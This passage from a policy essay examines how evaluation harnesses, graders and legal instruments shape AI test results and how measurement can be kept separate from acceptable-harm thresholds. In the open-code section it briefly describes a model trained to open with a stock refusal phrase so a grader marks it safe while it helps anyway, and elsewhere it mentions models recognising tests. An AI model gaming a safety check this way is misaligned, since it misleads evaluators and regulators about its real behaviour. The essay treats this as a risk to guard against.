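All three programs used the same questions and correct answers, but their programmers had chosen different ways to extract an answer. A standard that required only "accuracy on MMLU" would allow all three. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness later changed it to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun every model on the leaderboard. In effect, they treated the original code as the reference implementation, which was practical because Meta had adapted that code for its own paper.

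The agreement didn't extend to everyone who reported an MMLU score. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that developers were still using non-standard prompts, which made their scores hard to compare. Stanford tested models with simple, uniform prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction, so readers can check how the software interpreted a particular answer.

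### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The same problem recurred in 2026 with a larger gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI system must work out the rules and goal for itself. On 3 September, Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

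ARC Prize, which operates the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, describes two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives models from all providers the same minimal interface. It supplies the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to choose what to write in its visible notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

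The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, so the effect of the harness is clearer when the effort is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. When both were run at maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,000 and the Standard run about $26,000.

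The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well Astra performs with the features OpenAI designed for it. Its score is more useful to customers who plan to use those features and to governments that test for dangerous abilities. Attackers can use the same features, so a government that relied on the lower Standard score could underestimate the model.

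As with shared prompts, identical conditions may suit some models better than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra in September support its explanation.

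Many readers saw a comparison that mixed the two harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this mistake. Comparing both models on the Standard harness gives 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

A standard that relies on ARC-AGI-3 has to name the harness it requires. Both harnesses do what ARC Prize intended, so an order of precedence wouldn't help. Readers should treat a score reported without the harness name as incomplete.

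The company that hosts a model can also change the result. Stenstrom and colleagues sent the same 128 tasks to one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three hosting companies. The model scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. The host with the lowest score accepted only four images per request, while the protocol called for up to 13. The host with the middle score cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, although it advertised a limit eight times as high. They tested each host only once, so the gap between 62 and 68 may be partly chance, but the gap between 26 and the other two scores is too big to be chance.

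### Why internet standards need two implementations

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has long used independent implementations to test its documents. RFC 2026, *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), set out three levels for a standard. To reach the second, a specification needed at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, that worked together. Any option or feature not demonstrated in at least two such implementations had to be removed.

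RFC 6410 (2011), by Housley, Crocker and Burger, reduced the three levels to two and dropped the requirement for a formal report on implementations. It still required two independent implementations, and added that they must be in widespread use. A specification also can't reach the top level while it has known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones.

The rule works because ambiguous text causes visible failures. If two teams understand a sentence differently, their programs can't communicate, and somebody has to find out why. Graders don't exchange messages, so an evaluation standard would need a different test, such as whether two graders give the same labels to the same stored answers. A grader written by a second team from the buyer's protocol would have counted 18 unsafe answers where the reference grader counted 30, and people would have examined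 the 12 disputed ones.

If the graders use language models, those models should be independent too. Suppose two graders each mislabel 2% of the 500 answers, or ten answers each. If their mistakes are unrelated, the number of answers that both mislabel will average only 0.2. If both teams use the same grading model with similar instructions, the graders may share nearly all ten mistakes, and their agreement would then add little evidence that the labels are correct.

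In 2010 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, stopped work on Web SQL Database because its implementations weren't independent. The proposal would have let web pages store information in a database inside the browser, but every interested browser maker had used the same database program, SQLite. The draft even required browsers to support the version of the SQL language found in one particular release of SQLite, so on its central point it referred to existing code instead of specifying the behavior itself.

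The W3C's decision had a drawback, because SQLite worked well and the proposal already had working implementations. AI safety has fewer programmers than the web, so a strict rule requiring two implementations could delay a useful standard for years. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the standard as a draft, state that it has only one implementation, and wait for a second before calling it final.

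MLPerf, MLCommons's set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, combines written rules with reference code. Stenstrom and colleagues describe a "closed" division in which the rules fix the model, how the data is prepared and the accuracy a system must reach. Submitters also disclose their hardware, software engine, numerical precision and batching. They don't have to run the reference code and usually write their own faster code, which must do equivalent work. All submitters use the same load generator, the program that sends the queries and times the responses, so they can compete on speed but can't choose how it is measured.

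An evaluation standard could copy this division. Testers could write their own software for running models, as long as it sent the same prompts and settings, while a shared conformance suite checked their graders. But hardware companies write independent implementations at little cost to MLPerf because faster code helps them sell chips. Writing a second grader wouldn't help a company sell chatbots, so a government institute or a charity would probably have to pay for it. Current quality ratings also provide little incentive to write one. The rubric that Hawks and colleagues use for scientific benchmarks gives points for a public, well-documented reference solution but none for a second implementation.

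### Inspect, Moonshot and EIO-Agents

Evaluators already share a good deal of software. NAAIMES names two tools, Inspect and Moonshot, that send questions to models, handle errors and record the results. Both come with many public benchmarks. NAAIMES recommends such tools because they carry less risk of mistakes than home-made code and make tests easier for others to repeat.

UK AISI publishes Inspect, and the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, publishes Moonshot. Both tools are open source, so anyone can read the code, propose changes, or modify a copy, but the publishers decide what goes into the official versions. A tester who installs an update between two runs may get a different score even if they change nothing else, which is why NAAIMES asks testers to record the exact snapshot of the code they used.

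Inspect and Moonshot are tools and do not specify what a result should mean. If a grader in one of them ignores refusals in French, testers have to check the benchmark's paper or documentation to find out whether those refusals should count, and neither may cover the question.

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open specification from October for tests of AI agents, sets rules for drawing claims about an agent's behaviour from evidence, such as part of its answer or the record of a tool call. It also sets rules for turning those claims into a recommendation to pass, review or block the agent's release. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the specification, its reference software and the harness that produced its example records. Anyone can use the reference software without buying the company's products.

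A change of meaning must go through a public process. Somebody writes a proposal, others have at least 14 days to comment, and the maintainers approve the change after seeing a working implementation. This is more formal than the usual practice of merging a change into a code repository, but the company still controls the outcome. Bousetouane plans to hand control to a neutral group later.

The conformance suite has two main parts. The first is a set of "golden" records that the software must reproduce byte for byte. The second is a self-test that plants 31 defects in a valid record and checks that the verification software catches each one. One of these defects changes the recommendation from "block" to "review".

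The planted defects are better evidence than the golden records that the software is correct, because people can work out the correct result from the specification. The maintainers regenerate the golden records when they change the rules, so these records mainly show that the software still behaves as it did at the last release. Any mistake in that release would also be in the golden records.

Bousetouane has published the suite partly so that others can build a second implementation, but nobody has done so yet. It may be hard, because a second program would have to match the first one's behaviour byte for byte. Each record has a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the conversion code changes its output, and rebuilding a record requires the same version of the library. The code therefore has a lot of practical authority, even though the text officially defines the meaning.

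Under EIO-Agents, a language model's verdict never counts as proof. If a language model had marked the twelve refusals as unsafe, its verdict could lead at most to a human review, where someone who reads French might notice the mistake. A phrase-matching program counts as a deterministic check, so its mistaken verdicts about them could count as "proven" and lead to a recommendation to block model A. Bousetouane accepts that such checks can be wrong and says "proven" means only that a claim satisfies the evidence rules.

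### Open code and closed questions

The main argument for open code is that outsiders can find its faults. They could read the buyer's grader, see that its refusal phrases are all in English, and report the problem without seeing any of the 500 requests. Open code also saves money for small institutes, which can use an existing harness instead of writing their own.

Shared code also spreads mistakes. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard claimed that a fault in how EleutherAI's harness split text into tokens had lowered the scores of all LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. Hugging Face's account puts more weight on how the harness read the answers. Either way, the shared harness put a whole family of models at a disadvantage. Thirty testers writing their own harnesses would probably have made more mistakes in total, but they would not all have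 made the same one. However, a single repair to the shared harness could correct the scores for everyone.

Developers can also exploit an open grader. If they know that it marks answers containing "I can't help with that" as safe, they could train a model to begin every answer with those words and then help anyway. Publishing the code therefore makes it more important for people to read a random sample of the answers.

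None of this requires the test questions to be public. Testers have good reasons to hide them, as the discussion of leaderboards showed, and can still publish everything else. ARC Prize publishes its testing harness and some of its games but keeps other games private for official scores. OpenAI needed only the public material to work out how the harness limited its models' memory.

Similarly, Stenstrom and colleagues plan to release the protocol, the data formats and invented examples, but keep the 128 tasks private. They admit that a private set of tasks is "unfalsifiable by the reader" and recommend, as the next step, that other testers apply the same protocol to public tasks.

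The buyer's tester could publish the protocol, the grader and a conformance suite of invented requests, with answers in at least ten languages. The 500 real requests and model A's answers would stay on the tester's computers. A second organisation could then write its own grader from the protocol and send it to the tester, who would run it on the stored answers and publish only each grader's count and the number of disagreements. If the counts were 30 and 18, readers would know that something was wrong without seeing any of the requests.

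## How laws, buyers and insurers use measurement protocols

A written protocol obliges nobody to run it, however good its grader. The obligation has to come from a legislature, a regulator, a buyer or an insurer who refers to the protocol in a rule, a contract or a policy. The protocol can then serve five governance functions:

| Function | How the test of model A could serve it | Closest real case |
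|---|---|---|
| Common evidence for several authorities | Three regulators accept the same report | Chemical safety tests, which more than 40 countries accept from one another |
| Trigger for duties | A rate above 7% obliges the developer to notify a regulator | Limits on training computation in EU and US state laws |
| Term in a contract | The buyer may cancel if the rate goes above 7% | Insurance that pays out if a chatbot's accuracy drops |
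| Basis for audit | An auditor checks the report and repeats part of the test | The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 |
| Record for liability | A fraud victim shows a court that the developer knew about the 6% | California's rule on audits as evidence in lawsuits |

The AI laws described here specify who must test or audit but leave the method to others. None of them names a protocol for testing how a model behaves.

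### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a shared protocol. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As El Filali and Bedar point out, developers must evaluate such a model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't name them. Developers therefore have to define much of their own duty.

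Somebody has to turn the words of the law into a test. For their Systemic Risk Index, Emmerson and colleagues linked each benchmark to a specific harm, and each harm to one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice. They linked benchmarks to harms first because the legal categories are broad, while a benchmark usually measures one narrow behaviour. They accept that other experts could reasonably choose other benchmarks. Two developers could therefore both test for "loss of control" in good faith and have no comparable results.

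Article 55 gives developers three ways to show that they comply:

- They can rely on the code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.
- They can follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the standard gives a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that a developer who follows it complies with the law, though only on the points that the standard covers.
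- They can convince the Commission that some other method is adequate.

Signing the code gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can still examine whether the developer did what it promised.

The code requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but any good protocol has these qualities, so many different protocols could satisfy the code. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and lets each developer define the level of risk it will accept.

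Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under it since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

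### Voluntary federal tests

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. NIST's guides are voluntary, and El Filali and Bedar note that its AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but does not specify how much testing is enough. They find that the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI does not specify this either, and that the evidence a company needs depends on how it will use the model.

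The US government also offers its own voluntary tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a framework in August for checking whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June had called for the framework. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides how much training computation brings a model within the order's scope, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

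On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Press accounts describe legally unenforceable promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor hired under the accord would still need criteria to audit against.

### Illinois: a required auditor without a required test

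Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue who have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. California and New York use the same computation threshold, which is ten times the EU's. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

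Even this simple trigger needs a rule for which computation to count. The Act includes computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers a model that used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations in its original training run and 0.2 × 10²⁶ afterwards. The model would not be covered if the Act counted only the original run. The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

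From 2028, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and reduces the risk. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the Act doesn't name any. Every year an independent auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result.

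Since developers set their own capability thresholds, the audit can reward them for promising less. Suppose one developer says it will accept unsafe answers to up to 10% of weapons requests. Its model gives unsafe answers to 2%, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. A competitor sets its limit at 1%, also measures 2% and releases its model anyway, so the auditor has to report a deviation. The two models are equally safe on this test, but only the developer with the stricter limit has broken its promise.

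A developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the developer raised the limit, critics could at least see the change.

TechNet, an industry group, objected to the audit while the bill was before the legislature. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes its representative as saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. They may be competent to do it, but competent auditors can still reach different verdicts without a common method. TechNet's complaint is a good argument for writing a measurement standard before 2028.

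Under the three state laws, one set of documents can also serve several authorities. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Mondaq reports that OpenAI responded with a single governance framework designed to fit all three laws. Although the states have aligned their paperwork requirements, a common framework doesn't make different developers' test results comparable.

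### California: auditors who bring their own methods

California enacted two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), but nobody is required to hire one. A state agency must publish the selection criteria by 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

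The legislature removed two stronger provisions before passing the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions, including one that would have had a state body develop standards for the assessments. The law as passed has the agency consider existing standards and consult working groups. Each IVO could therefore measure unsafe answers differently. IVOs must submit yearly summaries of their methods, so the state will at least be able to see how far the methods differ.

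The other provision concerned lawsuits. An early version gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if their model held a certificate when somebody was hurt. The court would have assumed that the developer was careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would therefore have had a strong incentive to get a certificate and to choose a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

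This is a better use of a measurement. If model A helps a fraudster, its developer can point to an audited rate of 6% as evidence that it tested carefully. The victim can use the same report to show that the developer knew of 28 unsafe answers about fraud and released the model anyway. The court can weigh both points if the report contains enough detail.

| Instrument | Does it name a protocol? | Does it name an auditor or tester? | Does it name a threshold? |
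|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | No, but it demands standardised protocols with certain qualities | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 10²⁵ operations for coverage; developers define acceptable risk |
| NIST's guides | They describe good practice | No | No |
| Federal hacking tests | A voluntary government framework | The government | An agency head decides which models are covered |
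| White House accord | None reported | An external auditor | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million for coverage; developers define dangerous capabilities |
| California SB 813 | No, auditors propose their own | State-designated auditors, whom nobody has to hire | No |
| California AB 1405 | It sets standards for auditors' conduct | Registered auditors | No |

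### Contracts and insurance policies

A buyer doesn't need to wait for a legislature. The buyer in the example could put the limit into the contract:

> The supplier shall test the model every three months with 500 new requests under protocol version 1.3. If the model gives more than 35 unsafe answers, the supplier shall repeat the test within ten days. If the model again gives more than 35, the buyer may cancel.

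The repeat test reduces the risk that a buyer cancels because of random variation. If model A's true rate stays at 6%, each test has about a 15% chance of producing more than 35 unsafe answers. A buyer who could cancel after a single bad result would have a 48% chance of being able to do so within a year, even though the true rate had not changed. Requiring a second failure lowers that chance to about 9%. A model whose true rate had risen to 10% would still fail both tests about 97% of the time.

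The contract should also say what happens if a company withdraws the model that grades the answers. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, found this to be a serious practical risk when it tested language models that recommend homes. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends planning for a replacement. The parties could attach a conformance suite to the contract and accept a new grader only if it passed.

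Public buyers have begun to ask for tests too. White House guidance on buying AI from April 2025 (memorandum M-25-22) tells federal agencies to keep monitoring a system's performance after purchase, but largely lets them choose the tests. In Britain, private demand supports an AI assurance industry. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 companies selling AI assurance, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, though independent specialists make up a fairly small part of the industry.

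Insurers can use a measurement as a baseline. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that some insurers at Lloyd's of London had started to sell cover for losses caused by faulty chatbots, through a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. The policy pays only if the system does worse than Armilla originally expected, for example if its share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. Such a policy works only if both figures come from the same protocol. Otherwise, the insurer and the customer could dispute whether a change in the test caused the drop.

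A measured rate is less useful for setting the price. Suppose the buyer's product receives 1,000 hazardous requests a year. At 6%, model A gives 60 unsafe answers. If one in 100 of those leads to a claim of $200,000, the insurer should expect to pay

60 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $120,000 a year.

Across the confidence interval for model A, 3.9% to 8.1%, this cost ranges from $78,000 to $162,000. But the "one in 100" is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the cost could be $12,000 or $1.2 million. Until insurers have a history of claims, a more precise test will do little to make their prices more accurate.

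### How countries share chemical tests

Chemicals regulation has used shared measurement rules since 1981, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under the OECD's rules, authorities in the other member countries must accept the data. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have since joined the system.

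The system has three parts. The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to run each kind of test, such as one for skin irritation. Its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice govern how a laboratory plans, records and archives a study. Governments inspect laboratories and audit studies to check that laboratories follow these principles, and share their findings with one another. Inspection was clearly needed by then, because in the 1970s US investigators had discovered fabricated safety studies at Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory.

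Each country then uses the shared data to make its own decisions and set its own limits. After reading the same study, one authority may allow a pesticide and another may ban it because they judge the risk, the alternatives or their farmers' needs differently. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year, chiefly by avoiding duplicate tests. The OECD was assessing its own programme, but savings of this kind are plausible because a single long-term animal study can take years.

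AI testing could save money in the same way. If ten authorities each commissioned an audit at $300,000, the lowest price in the AI Assurance Levels proposal, they would spend $3 million in total. If they shared one audit and each spent $30,000 reviewing it, they would spend $600,000. Sharing would save even more of the scarce experts' time, and fewer people would have to see dangerous test questions.

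But several of the conditions that make the chemical system work are missing:

| Condition | Chemicals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The tested object stays the same | A pure substance has fixed properties | Developers change models and safeguards, sometimes without notice |
| People agree on what to measure | Broad agreement on most standard tests | Disputes about harm, and few agreed tests |
| Governments inspect the laboratories | National inspection programmes | No equivalent programme for AI testers |
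| Authorities must accept the data | A binding international decision | No general duty |
| The object can't prepare for the test | A chemical doesn't know the guideline | Developers can train on a published test, and models may recognise one |

The last and most awkward difference is that developers can train an AI system to do well on a known test. Manufacturers cannot do this with a pesticide, so the OECD can publish its guidelines in full. Developers would prepare much more for a shared AI test than for ten separate ones, since passing it would open ten markets at once. Authorities would have to share the method and keep drawing new, secret items. They should also occasionally pay for a test by a second laboratory, because a mistake in a single shared test would mislead all ten of them.

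A realistic start would be to share only the results that people agree on, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack. NAAIMES's members could agree on a protocol and inspect one another's laboratories long before their governments agreed on a limit. Some legal groundwork exists in SB 813, which directs California's agency to accept, as far as practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere if they meet its own.

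### The case for separating measurement from decision

The chemical system illustrates a general principle that one body should say how to measure and another should decide what result is acceptable. The argument for this principle has three premises.

One measurement can serve many decisions. A bank might tolerate model A's 7% on fraud while a school wants under 1%, and both can use the same report. This works only if the tester keeps the model's answers, because laws define harm differently. Illinois law, for instance, excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form without an AI model. An official there would have to regrade the 30 answers and remove any that merely repeated a public source.

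The second is that thresholds contain value judgements. Moving the limit from 7% to 5% would prevent some crimes and probably make the model refuse more honest customers. Testing can't show how many chemistry students it is acceptable to refuse in order to prevent one poisoning. People who answer to voters, customers or shareholders should make that choice.

The third is that a body which does both jobs will be tempted to adjust one to suit the other. Suppose an agency has promised a limit of 7%, and a model from an important national company gives unsafe answers to 45 of 500 requests, or 9%. Raising the limit would cause a scandal, but few people outside the agency would notice if it removed 25 "ambiguous" requests. If the model had given unsafe answers to 15 of those, its result would fall to 30 out of 475, or 6.3%. The limit can also be adjusted to suit the measurement, as when testers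 who know that their model scores 9% recommend a limit of 10%.

The evidence for this last premise is indirect. In the Gujarat experiment, many false pollution readings were just below the legal limit, so a known limit can distort a measurement when someone benefits from a pass. But those auditors did not set the limit, and their clients paid them. A body with its own money at stake may have a reason to measure well. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, promotes a standard for AI agents and combines audits against it with insurance. An insurer whose tests are too easy has to pay the resulting claims. The premise is strongest for public agencies and certifiers, who rarely bear the losses from a wrong pass.

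### Choosing what to measure is already political

Critics can reply that a value judgement enters before anyone sets a limit. NFHA and 17 other civil society groups argue this in their letter to NIST. They applied NIST's draft guide to models that recommend houses, looking for racial bias and for steering (directing buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods). They concluded that the "highest-stakes decisions" lie in defining what to measure and why.

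Whoever chooses the construct, the property a test is meant to measure, decides which harms others can consider. Suppose a model recommends suitable homes to 95% of white home buyers and 95% of Black home buyers, but in different parts of town. A test of suitability would show 95% for both groups and miss the difference in location. A regulator couldn't fix this later with a stricter limit, because the report wouldn't include any measure of that difference.

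This shows that measurement isn't neutral, but the case for separation doesn't depend on neutrality. Deciding what to look for and deciding how much of it to accept are both political choices, and it is still useful to make them in different places, where people can challenge each one. Most of what the groups ask for also fits into a measurement standard, including tests of whether a model treats identical requests differently by race, and results broken down by protected group. A committee could require both without saying how large a gap is illegal, which is a matter for legislatures and courts.

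The objection does affect who should write the standard. If only engineers choose the constructs, they may never include steering. Affected groups need a say when the constructs are chosen, and sending an agency a letter after it has finished the draft gives them only a weak one. A protocol could also report results under several definitions, so that the debate doesn't depend on a single one.

### When nobody decides

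Separating these roles can also give each party an excuse when a dangerous model stays on sale. The tester can say that it only measures, the developer that it followed its published framework, and the regulator that the law contains no limit, and all three may be telling the truth.

Illinois comes close to this. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer sets the threshold, the auditor checks whether the developer kept to its own framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The provisions on frameworks and audits do not make any public official responsible for judging whether a 10% limit for weapons requests is too lax.

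Merging the two jobs would not necessarily help, since a testing institute without legal powers can't stop a release. The better remedy is a law that specifies who must decide and by when. Chemicals authorities receive shared data and then have to act on an application. For AI, a law could require a named official to accept or reject each developer's threshold in writing within, say, 60 days. A legislature unwilling to do this should probably not call its audit a safety check.

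In their letter, the groups ask NIST to recommend what people should do when a test finds harm. NIST could reasonably list the options, such as repair, restriction or withdrawal, but whoever has the power to enforce the choice should make it for a product on sale.

### When "voluntary" stops being voluntary

A law can make a voluntary standard binding by citing it, and Illinois's Act provides a way to do this. A state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may choose to follow as a way of complying with the Act. The document must require incident reports and independent audits at least equivalent to those Illinois requires, so a guide to running benchmarks wouldn't qualify. Once a developer chooses this option, failing to meet the document's requirements violates the Act and can lead to a penalty, even if the document was originally voluntary guidance.

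In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to give the public free access to four toy safety standards, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. Private committees had written the standards, and standards bodies had been selling copies. An engineer who joins such a committee to help colleagues compare results may in effect be drafting legislation, and large companies can afford to send more engineers to these committees.

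Keeping measurement methods separate from limits on acceptable harm reduces the damage when a law cites a standard. A law that cites a pure measurement standard makes people test and report in a certain way, while one that cites a standard with a limit in it also adopts the standards committee's view of how much harm is acceptable. California's SB 813 says that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability.

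Lawmakers also have to choose which version of a protocol to cite. If a law refers to "the latest version", the committee can change everyone's legal duties by changing the grader. In the earlier example, fixing the grader's fault with foreign-language refusals moved model A from 6% to 3.6%. If the law cites version 1.2, the duty stays the same, but companies may have to keep using a grader with a known fault. Citing a dated version and reviewing that choice on a fixed schedule, perhaps every year, seems the less bad option. Contracts need the same rule, and the two parties can agree on it before the first test.
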